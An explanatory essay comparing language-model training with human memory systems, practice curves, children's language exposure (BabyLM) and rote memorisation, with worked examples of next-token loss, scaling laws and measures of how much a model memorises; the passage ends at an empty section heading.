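# How large language models learn compared with human skill acquisition and memorisation

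## Human memory systems and the training of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing what should come next. Its developers give it most of its ability by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the words that follow. People learn by practising, forming habits, memorising, taking instruction and working things out. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have been distinguishing these ways of learning, largely by studying patients who had lost one kind of memory and kept another.

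### Declarative and procedural memory

In 1953 surgeons removed much of the inner part of both temporal lobes from a man with epilepsy, known as H.M. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) reviews the case and the research it prompted. H.M. kept his intelligence and perception but could no longer form new memories of facts and events. He could hold a three-digit number in mind for fifteen minutes by constantly rehearsing it, but once something distracted him he forgot the whole episode. Yet over several days he learned mirror drawing (tracing a figure while seeing one's hand only in a mirror), though he did not remember practising it.

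For some years researchers treated motor learning as a special case that amnesia spared. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had amnesic patients practise reading words printed in mirror image. The patients learned the skill at a normal rate, though they remembered the task and the words poorly. Amnesia therefore spared more than motor learning, and Cohen and Squire proposed two kinds of memory to explain this.

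Declarative memory is memory for facts and events, which a person can usually state. Procedural memory is memory for how to do something, which shows in performance and is often hard to state. Squire and Wixted add that a declarative memory represents the world, so it is either true or false, and a person can compare it with other memories and use it in new settings. A procedural memory is a disposition to act, such as a pianist's fingering, which may be clumsy but cannot be false because it makes no claim. This difference matters a good deal for language models. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) groups skills with habits, priming (faster processing of something met before) and simple conditioning as "nondeclarative" memory, a collection of systems that depend on several brain structures.

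A single damaged memory system could also explain the mirror-reading result if recalling a training session is simply harder than reading backwards. Ruling out this explanation takes a second group of patients with the opposite pattern. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite results a double dissociation. *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996) reported one, though on a different task from mirror reading.

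In the weather prediction task, people forecast the weather from tarot cards. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes the standard version, in which each trial shows one, two or three of four cards, making 14 possible combinations. The participant predicts rain or sunshine and then sees the outcome. One card goes with rain on 75% of trials and another with sunshine on 75%, while each of the other two goes with one outcome on only 57%. Because the same cards can precede rain on one trial and sunshine on another, remembering particular trials should help very little. *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (Knowlton, Squire and Gluck) reports that, in an experiment of this type, amnesic patients improved from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as healthy controls.

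In 1996, Knowlton and colleagues compared amnesic patients with patients who had Parkinson's disease, which damages the neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain. The amnesic patients learned the task normally but had severely impaired memory of the training episode. The Parkinson's patients remembered the episode but failed to learn the task. A difference in test difficulty could not explain both results if there were only one memory system, so the researchers concluded that two learning systems work in parallel.

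The patient data are stronger than the assumption about how people solve the task. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* reports that amnesic patients matched controls early in training, at least for the first 50 trials. But healthy people do not seem to learn the odds attached to all four cards gradually, as the task's designers supposed. When Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues gave a modified version to 22 young adults and analysed their choices pattern by pattern, most relied mainly on the two strong cards and used the weak ones only secondarily. When the two strong cards appeared together and predicted opposite outcomes, the weak cards made no difference to the choice. The overall score could not have revealed this, because people with quite different strategies score above chance. The same problem arises when someone infers from a language model's test score how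 the model got its answers.

Squire and Wixted's review describes another experiment, in which participants had to learn which object was correct in each of eight pairs. Healthy volunteers memorised the answers in fewer than 80 trials. Profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000, but they also ended above 90% correct. When the experimenters then changed the format of the task, the patients' performance collapsed. They had learned the right responses without being aware of it, and what they had learned was tied to the exact conditions of training.

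Not every skill should be classed as purely procedural memory, however. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, divide skilled action into acuity, the precision of a movement, and the selection of the right action. They argue that selection requires knowledge of facts, though acuity may not. A tennis player, for example, has to know what to do in order to begin doing it, whether or not she can put it into words. They point out that H.M. received verbal instructions each time he did his task, so the experimenters supplied the facts he could not retain. If they are right, H.M. acquired only part of a skill. That seems a fair reading of the case, and it is consistent with the double dissociation, since the two systems can be separate in the brain and still both contribute to the same skill.

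### From stated instructions to fluent skill

In the 1960s, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner proposed a three-stage model of how the two kinds of memory combine over time. A person learning to change gear in a manual car goes through all three stages.

In the cognitive stage, a learner driver changes gear by following instructions: lift the foot off the accelerator, press the clutch, move the lever from first to second, release the clutch slowly, and press the accelerator again. She recites the steps or hears them from the instructor, and has to attend to each one, so she can't hold a conversation. The car lurches. In the associative stage, after some hours of driving, the steps begin to run together. She drops movements that didn't work and learns to feel when the clutch engages. In the autonomous stage, changing gear takes so little attention that she can talk while doing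 it, but she may have to mime the action to tell a friend which foot moves first.

The stages only describe the change. John Anderson, another psychologist, proposed a mechanism for it, which he called knowledge compilation. The learner first holds the instructions as declarative facts, and a general-purpose routine interprets them by retrieving and carrying out one step at a time. This is slow and fills working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. Practice builds each fact into a specific rule, such as "if the aim is to change up and the clutch is down, move the lever to second", so the driver no longer has to retrieve the instruction. Anderson called this proceduralisation. Practice also merges rules that regularly follow one another, which he called composition, so that the sound of a straining engine sets off the whole sequence. The compiled version is fast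 because it skips the intermediate steps, which also makes it hard to inspect or to alter halfway.

Evidence from amnesia counts somewhat against this account. Patients who could not remember the task from one session to the next still learned mirror reading at a normal rate, so not every skill requires a lasting declarative memory. Stanley and Krakauer's point about H.M. suggests that fresh instructions at each session may make up for the missing memory.

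Researchers also disagree about what happens to the rules once a learner becomes an expert. In Anderson's account, the expert runs compiled versions of them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Stanley and Krakauer quote and disagree with, thought the expert stops using rules altogether, rather than using them unconsciously, just as a proficient cyclist no longer uses training wheels. The dispute is unsettled, so one should be careful about saying that people follow rules and models do not, since a practised driver may not be following any.

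### How training changes a model's weights

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token is a word or part of one, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and combines these with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Large models have many billions of weights. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, which a standard formula converts into probabilities that add up to one.

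Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of next-token prediction on a very large body of text. The quantity that it reduces is the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. The sum runs over all positions in the text. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. This total is also minus the logarithm of 0.1, the product of the three probabilities, so lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability was close to 1, and a great deal if it was close to 0.

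To lower the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. We can work through one step by hand if we pretend that only three tokens exist and that their scores are the weights. In this example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2. The next token in the text is "Canberra", so the loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20.

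For this kind of loss, the gradient on each score equals the token's probability, minus one if that token occurred. That gives +0.5 for Sydney, −0.7 for Canberra and +0.2 for Melbourne. With a step size of 1, the program subtracts these numbers from the scores, so Sydney's falls by 0.5, Canberra's rises by 0.7 and Melbourne's falls by 0.2. Converting the scores back to probabilities gives the third column below, and the loss drops to 0.57. The last column gives the same calculation for a text in which the next word was "Sydney".

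| Next token | Before | After a text with "Canberra" | After a text with "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

(One column doesn't add up to exactly one because of rounding.) In a real model, the scores depend on all the weights together, the steps are far smaller, and each step averages over many tokens, so a single sentence rarely changes a probability this much. But the result in the last column also applies to real models, because the loss contains no term for truth and is calculated the same way for false sentences as for true ones. Pretrained models come to favour "Canberra" to the extent that the training texts do, or that other things in those texts make it the better prediction.

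Several other kinds of learning build on pretraining. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model's weights further on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as examples of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may come from a person's rating or from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs. In-context learning changes no weights. The model uses information or examples in the prompt, and it loses what it picked up when the prompt is gone. Before answering, a model may also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it can use to produce the answer.

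A language model's weights resemble human procedural memory in one respect, since both pretraining and the learning of the tarot task proceed by many small corrections. But pairing the weights with procedural memory and the prompt with declarative memory does not work well, because the weights hold what a person would count as both facts and skills. The same update that makes a model grammatical also makes it more likely to name Canberra as Australia's capital. In people, brain lesions can impair one kind of memory and spare the other. One theory, complementary learning systems, holds that brains need a fast learner and a slow one. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network separates facts from skills internally, because the training procedure alone does not show this.

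### Objective, process and finished system

Someone who compares a language model with a person may be comparing their training objectives, their learning processes or the finished systems. The training objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. The learning process is how experience changes the learner, including how much experience is needed and in what order. The finished system is the learner after training, with its resulting abilities and internal workings.

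Arguments about language models often confuse the training objective, the mechanisms a model learns, and the output it produces. "It only predicts the next token" describes the objective of pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where the objective is reward, and it reveals very little about the finished system, because one objective can produce many mechanisms. In the tarot task, for example, people get the same cards and the same kind of feedback but arrive at different strategies. Similarly, a model that writes a proof as good as a mathematician's has given no evidence that it learned mathematics the way she did, or from a comparable amount of study.

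Even for a finished system, we need to distinguish what it can do from how it does it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human cognitive abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) focus on what a system can accomplish and deliberately leave open how it does so. This approach suits measurement, but it is not enough for a claim about mechanism, such as the claim that models lack a certain internal process.

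Burnell and colleagues also separate the model from the system around it. A deployed product has standing instructions and tools, and it sometimes calls on other models. They recommend testing the whole system, partly because outsiders often cannot isolate the model, but they concede that the intelligence credited to the model then depends on these additions. They also recommend giving people the same instructions and tools. For a fair comparison, a person should have pencil and paper when the model may write out its working, and should have to answer at once when the model must.

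### Three claims about current models

These distinctions make it possible to state three common doubts about language models precisely enough that evidence could refute them. All three are about the finished systems that people use in 2026.

1. No fact checking: when a model produces a factual statement, no process compares that statement with other information and then corrects or withholds it if the two conflict.
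2. No explicit rules: on a task that one procedure solves in every case, a model does not carry out the procedure. It relies on resemblance to its training material, or on heuristics, shortcuts that work for many cases without being correct for all.
3. No coordinating process: nothing in a model keeps a goal in force, suppresses unsuitable responses, switches between tasks and monitors progress.

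The claim about facts could hold even if models were accurate. A model could be right nearly always because its training texts were, and still check nothing. To refute the claim, experimenters would have to show that some signal of conflict or doubt, inside the model or in its written working, changes what the model goes on to assert, and that removing or reversing the signal changes the assertion too. A model writing "let me verify that" would not be enough, since the phrase is likely text whether or not any checking follows. A product that looks things up in a search engine might refute the claim for the whole system but not for the model alone, so the two should be judged separately.

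To test whether a model has learned a rule or relies on resemblance to its training examples, researchers can keep the procedure the same and use cases unlike those in training, such as longer numbers, unfamiliar symbols, or a familiar puzzle with one condition altered. If the model relies on resemblance, its accuracy should fall as the cases become less similar. Accuracy that holds up on new cases counts against such reliance, and evidence that the model computes the intermediate steps and that its answer depends on them counts more. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because people who know long multiplication also make more mistakes as the numbers grow. It supports reliance on resemblance only if slips and limited working memory would not produce the same fall in a person with the same aids.

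The claim about coordination is the hardest to pin down. Psychologists speak of executive control, and Burnell and colleagues list planning, inhibition and cognitive flexibility as executive functions, with the monitoring of one's own thinking under metacognition. Each of these has behavioural tests, and a model that consistently failed them would support the claim. Passing them would show that the model has the abilities, but not that a single process supplies them, since a collection of separate learned responses might produce the same results. To refute the claim as worded, someone would have to find a mechanism that serves several of these functions across unrelated tasks and show that disturbing it disrupts them together. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to people and require no more of the model than anyone has established for the brain.

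Each claim also has a weaker version. A single well-documented counterexample disproves "Models never check facts", but testing "Models do not check facts reliably" requires measuring how often models check facts over a stated range of questions and comparing that rate with how often people check theirs.

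## How performance improves with practice and with data

Since the 1920s, psychologists have plotted how people improve with practice, and AI researchers now make similar plots of how language models improve with more data. In both cases, improvement is rapid at first and then slows, and researchers have fitted the same kind of formula to both curves.

### The power law of practice

The power law of practice gives the time T that a person takes on the Nth trial of a task:

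T = aN^(−b)

Here a is the time on the first trial, and b sets how fast the time falls. If someone first takes 10 seconds to solve a type of puzzle and b is 0.3, every tenfold increase in practice halves the time.

| Trial | Time (seconds) | Saved since the row above | Saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | | |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.0014 |

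The first nine repetitions save twice as much time as the next ninety. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that learning follows this power law everywhere, and explained it by chunking, in which a learner keeps combining small patterns into larger ones. A typist, for example, masters "th", then "the", then whole phrases. The small patterns come up constantly, so learning them helps at once, but a phrase such as "yours sincerely" comes up only once, at the end of a letter. Improvement therefore slows even if the typist learns new chunks at a steady rate, because each one is useful less often than the last.

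Gordon Logan's instance theory explains improvement without using chunks. A child who works out 7 + 5 by counting stores the answer, and stores it again each time the problem comes up. When the child next sees the problem, the stored answers race against each other and against the counting, and the child uses whichever finishes first. As stored answers accumulate, the fastest one tends to arrive sooner, but each addition helps less. The lowest number in a roll of dice follows the same pattern, averaging 3.5 with one die, 2.5 with two, 2.0 with three and 1.8 with four. The skill has become automatic once retrieval is nearly always faster than counting.

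### Averages that hide individual learners

Much of the evidence for the power law came from curves averaged over many people. In 2000 the psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort looked at learners individually and found that an exponential curve usually fitted better. On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same fraction of the time the learner can still save, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks with practice. In the puzzle example, one more trial cuts the time by about 3% at trial 10 but only 0.3% at trial 100.

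Averaging across learners can produce this shrinkage by itself. Suppose two people could each cut eight seconds from their time with practice. In every session, one removes half of the remaining excess and the other removes a tenth. Each person's rate stays constant, but their average excess falls by 30% in the first session and by only about 10% in the tenth, because by then almost all of it is the slow learner's. With many learners of different speeds, the average can look like a power law.

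*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) is a later analysis that avoids this error. For a clear majority of the task types it covers, the data supported a delayed exponential, in which improvement is slow at first. Averaging may also happen within one person. If a skill has several components that improve at different speeds, their combined time could follow something like a power law while each component follows an exponential. People may well form chunks and store answers, but the power law is weaker evidence for either theory than it seemed in 1981.

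### Scaling laws and sudden gains

For language models, researchers call the corresponding regularities scaling laws. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, summarise a range of studies in which average loss on new text falls as a power of the number of weights and of the amount of training data. Others have fitted similar laws to compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run. For data, the law has this form:

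L = L∞ + kD^(−α)

D is the amount of data, L∞ is the loss that would remain however much data the model had, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from the results. Exponents like α tend to be small. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for loss against the number of weights in Pythia, a family of open models. At that rate, a model ten times as large has a loss about 17% lower, and a model would have to be roughly 4,000 times as large to halve the loss. The largest of the seven models they tested did not fit the curve.

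Total loss falls smoothly with scale, yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to reconcile the two. It treats a network's knowledge as a set of indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or an arithmetic routine. A network either has a given piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. As in the averaging argument, many abrupt changes average out to a smooth curve, but here the average is over skills rather than people.

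Suppose predicting text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned only the first n skills still does badly wherever another is required, and the frequencies of the remaining skills add up to roughly 1/n. Going from ten skills to a hundred therefore cuts the excess loss to about a tenth. But the hundredth skill is a hundred times rarer than the tenth, so if a model needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, learning a hundred skills takes a hundred times as much data as learning ten. A hundredfold increase in data thus cuts the excess loss to about a tenth, which is a power law with an exponent of ½, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

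Michaud and colleagues first trained a small network on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of a hundred contained an odd number of ones, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the total loss fell smoothly.

In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens fell at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once. They may be right, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a single skill that improved gradually could produce the same smooth curve.

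Later work has strengthened the case in simple settings and complicated it elsewhere. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained networks on 64 odd-or-even tasks. The total loss fell over a stretch of training 22.6 times as wide as the loss on the median task did. When a task combined two components, its loss could fall in two steps, one per component. The networks tended to learn a skill earlier if more examples needed it, or if skills they already had made it easier to learn. Changing only how often each task appeared could reverse the order, so that networks learned a composite task without first learning the simpler task inside it.

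In real language models, a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues found breakthroughs on groups of examples that the average loss had hidden. Minniti and colleagues, who cite the study, warn that a jump on a task may reflect one new computation or several partial ones arriving together. The Domino model in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) is a rival to the quantization model's account of the order in which skills arrive. It also assumes discrete skills, but under some conditions it predicts the same exponent for model size and for training steps, whereas the quantization model predicts different ones. A smooth power law in the total loss is not enough to tell which model is right.

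A sudden gain in performance need not come from sudden learning. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites work on abilities that combine several smoothly improving skills. If a task takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90% and then to 98% raises success on the whole task from 11% to 35% and then to 82%. Scoring only the final answers might make this gradual improvement look like sudden understanding.

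### Where the comparison of curves breaks down

A practice curve plots one learner's performance on one task against the number of attempts. A scaling law plots loss against the size of a whole training run, which covers every task in the text at once, and each point usually comes from a different model. Practice curves mostly measure how fast people produce answers, but more training does not make a given model process a token faster. Loss instead measures how little probability the model gave to the text that followed.

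One model's loss on a single skill during training would be a better match for a human practice curve. In the artificial tasks, that loss stays flat, then falls steeply, then flattens again, somewhat like the delayed exponential. Measuring a human counterpart of a scaling law would require some people to have grown up with a hundred times as much experience as others, and no such people exist.

### How much language a child hears

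Researchers can still compare children's exposure to language with a model's by counting words. In BabyLM, a research competition that began in 2023, entrants train language models on no more words than a child might encounter. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear, or between 24 and 84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to 100 million to set the limit.

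BERT, a small model by today's standards, was trained on more than 3 billion words. The commonly quoted figure for Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, is 15 trillion tokens, even for the version with 8 billion weights. At roughly three words to every four tokens, that is about 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times the BabyLM limit. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

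That ratio compares the amounts of text used to learn rather different things. As the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), even a mediocre language model has learned about far more subjects than any person has. Much of the extra text is presumably needed for that breadth. A fairer comparison would cover only what children learn from their 100 million words, above all the language itself.

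### What models learn from a child's share of words

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best BabyLM entries and similar models on tests of grammar. The most common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. PoSH-Bench works the same way but focuses on constructions that children rarely hear.

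| Test | Who or what took it | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| BLiMP | GPT-BERT | 10 million words | 81% |
| BLiMP | GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| BLiMP | Individual adults | | about 90% |
| BLiMP | Adults' judgements combined | | 96% |
| PoSH-Bench | GPT-2 | 10 million words | 65% |

GPT-2 is an older design that learns only by predicting the next token. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, also learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides.

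These are respectable scores for so little text, and most of the gain comes within the first 10 million words. Other research also finds that small models learn a fair amount of grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that models from the 2024 round had learned a diverse set of grammatical constructions, including some that look identical on the surface.

The GPT-2 models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored barely above chance at turning statements into questions, and increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. To make a question out of "The boy who is smiling can sing", an English speaker moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process grammar much as adults do by the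 age of five, after about 50 million words. At the yearly rates behind the BabyLM limit, a five-year-old would have heard at most 35 million, so children may need even less data.

The third round of BabyLM, held in 2025, limited entrants to ten passes through the text, because children don't hear everything said to them dozens of times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that with 100 million words, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, while GPT-BERT, which the organisers retrained as a baseline, reached 63.0. With 10 million words, a new entry scored slightly higher, 58.3 to 57.3.

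Charpentier and colleagues also found that this much text was too little for robust in-context learning. They cite earlier evidence that a mechanism needed for in-context learning develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Another study from the round found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary conventions of conversation. Models' average scores on the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise.

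Nearly all of this concerns English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round of the BabyLM challenge that adds Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate contest with a limit of 102 million Chinese words.

### Why children need fewer words

The oldest explanation is innate structure. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, so they must be born with constraints on which ones to consider. Language models have no constraints specific to language. If one reached human-level grammar from as many words as a child hears, it would show that a learner doesn't need such constraints. Some researchers claim that models have already done this, but Bazin and colleagues find that the BabyLM results do not support the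 claim. They also say that the models' failures do not prove Chomsky right, since another learner without innate grammar might succeed.

A second explanation is that children get much more than words, since they see, touch and hear the things people are talking about. So far, adding pictures has not helped models much. No picture-and-text entry beat the organisers' models in 2024, and the only one in 2025 did worse than them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models with pictures tend to do worse on purely linguistic tests than models without. However, captioned photographs provide much less than a child's experience does, and having to use image data that the organisers had already processed may have held entrants back.

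Gwern objects to this explanation on other grounds. He argues that the eye takes in a huge amount of data, but most of it is predictable from what came just before, so it may teach very little. He adds that blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. That seems to be good evidence that the sheer volume of sensory input isn't the explanation, but weaker evidence against sensory input altogether, since a blind child still has touch, hearing and other people.

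Children can also choose what to attend to, whereas a model in pretraining is given whatever text comes next. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that children pick well, since they will watch the same video hundreds of times. In BabyLM, which has tested something close to this idea, arranging the text from easy to hard by hand gave no consistent benefit, but methods that adapted to the model's progress did better. The best language score with 10 million words in 2025 came from a model whose training concentrated on the words it currently predicted worst. It led by only one point, so this kind of choice explains little of the gap between children and models.

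Feedback from a teacher has not closed the gap either. In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, entrants could have a larger model correct or score their own model's writing. The winner of that track averaged 54.4 on the language tests, below the best models trained only on text. But receiving feedback is different from choosing what to learn, and no BabyLM track lets a model ask about something it has observed in the world.

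Training regimes also differ. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed speech scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on as much Wikipedia text, even though speech to children is simpler than written prose and might be easier to learn from. Other comparisons favour child-directed speech. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) reports that it improved grammatical judgements when a model learned a single language, while Wikipedia text was better for tasks about meaning. What the model has to predict and how it is built seem to matter more than the type of text. When Charpentier and colleagues trained GPT-BERT and GPT-2 on the same 100 million words, the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tests and GPT-2 averaged 55.4. However, GPT-BERT learns to fill in hidden words with the help of later ones, which is probably not how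 children listen, so its higher score doesn't explain how children learn.

Gwern's own explanation, which he calls speculative, is that brains are heavily overparameterised and learn at a high learning rate. An overparameterised network has far more adjustable connections than its data seems to require, and the learning rate sets how much each update changes them. In his view, ordinary training settles on the nearest solution that works, which relies on memorised detail. Large updates would keep knocking a vast network out of such solutions until it reached one that generalises. The network would retain little along the way, which might also explain why people forget their early childhood and take so long to grow up.

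Gwern draws on two observations about artificial networks. Larger networks learn more from each example. Some small networks memorise a set of sums and fail on new ones for a long time, but learn to solve those too with further training, which is called grokking. He cites a very loose estimate that the brain has 100 trillion connections, compared with roughly 0.1 trillion weights in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

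The hypothesis remains untested. Grokking is best documented on tiny problems, and it is unclear what in a brain would correspond to a learning rate. The idea would explain many oddities at once, which is a reason to test it but only weak evidence that it is true, since Gwern already knew of the oddities when he came up with it. He proposes testing it by training a network of more than 10 trillion weights, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about as much text as BabyLM allows. He expects such a network to do badly until late in training and to memorise little, but to handle hard new problems much better than current models. If it never got beyond memorising its small corpus, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

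## Rote memorisation in people and in models

Rote memorisation means storing a particular sequence well enough to reproduce it, with or without understanding it. Generalisation means performing correctly on cases outside the training material. A right answer can come from either, so distinguishing them requires a measurement that excludes the effect of general knowledge. Psychologists encountered this problem first, because knowing the language helps a good deal when someone learns a poem by heart.

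### Ebbinghaus and the forgetting curve

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied rote memorisation by learning lists of nonsense syllables himself, as his only participant, and published the results in 1885. He read each list at a fixed pace until he could recite it without a mistake. Seven syllables took one reading, twelve took about 17, and twenty-four took about 44. A stanza of Byron's *Don Juan*, some 80 syllables long, took only about eight. He estimated that the same number of nonsense syllables would have taken 70 or 80 readings, so sense, grammar and rhyme reduced the work by about nine tenths.

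Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by relearning old lists and calculating the savings, the share of the original effort he no longer needed. If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 660 seconds to relearn a day later, the savings were 34%.

| Time since learning | Savings |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% |
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 9 hours | 36% |
| 1 day | 34% |
| 6 days | 25% |
| 31 days | 21% |

Most of the loss comes in the first hour, and after that the curve flattens. Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment in 2015, again with one participant, and got a similar curve. Measuring savings also detects memories that a recall test would miss. After a month, Ebbinghaus might have been unable to recite a list, but relearning it took a fifth less work than learning it the first time.

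Ebbinghaus also found that repetitions work better when they are spread out. For one set of lists, 38 readings over three days were as effective as 68 readings in a single day. Later experiments have confirmed this spacing effect many times, and the best gap between sessions is longer when a person needs to remember the material for longer.

People can remember the items on a list but get their order wrong. In serial recall, where people have to repeat a list in sequence, they do best on the first few items and fairly well on the last. Many of their mistakes are swaps between neighbouring items.

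### Separating stored text from general knowledge

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, divide what a model has stored about its training data into two parts. Generalisation is what the model knows about the process that produces such data. For English text, that would include grammar and common knowledge. Unintended memorisation is what it knows about the particular texts it saw, over and above that. The formula for the second part is:

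mem_U = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

X is the training data, Θ is the process that produced it, and Θ̂ is the trained model. H is the number of bits needed to describe X when whatever follows the bar is already known, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The first term is therefore the number of bits needed to specify the exact texts to someone who already knows everything regular about them. The second is the number needed if that person also has the trained model. The difference is the information about the exact texts that the model must contain. Generalisation is whatever else the model holds about the data.

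Under this definition, a correct answer to an arithmetic problem does not prove memorisation. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and includes all 31 digits of the answer. A model that outputs those digits may have stored them or calculated them by multiplying. Someone who knows arithmetic needs almost no extra bits to write down the answer, so the first term is close to zero and almost nothing counts as memorised.

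The true process that generates English is unknown, so researchers use a larger model trained on much more text in its place. A text to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. Suppose a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the larger model and 40 with the trained model. The trained model then holds 60 bits of information about that sentence. If the trained model had taken 110 bits, the count would be zero, because the calculation uses whichever model encodes the sentence in fewer bits.

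The larger model is a weak stand-in for general knowledge, because if it has also memorised a famous speech, the measure will count the smaller model's copy as general knowledge. The measure also does not distinguish stored wording from stored facts, since stored facts about how a particular story ends also make its last page easier to predict.

### How much a model can store

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues used a method much like Ebbinghaus's. They trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so a model could lower its loss only by storing them.

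The models memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can memorise roughly 5,000 of these sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

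Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated passages of web text. As the training set grew, the models stored more about particular passages until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they stored less about particular passages and learned general patterns instead. Loss on new text rose as the data approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and what the passages have in common also applies to new ones.

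The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of passages and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. With the largest sets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages they had never seen. The few remaining successes came from predicting ordinary text well.

Current models are trained on far more text than they have the capacity to memorise. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per token. Divided equally, that leaves 192 bits for a novel of 100,000 tokens, enough for 24 characters of plain text.

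This is an extrapolation, since the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured was 400 times smaller. It has some support at intermediate sizes, where a formula based on the capacity estimate predicted fairly closely how well a simple test could detect whether a passage had been in the training data of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure, because even a model that could fill all 16 bits of every weight with stored text would have less than 0.01 bits per token.

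### Delayed generalisation

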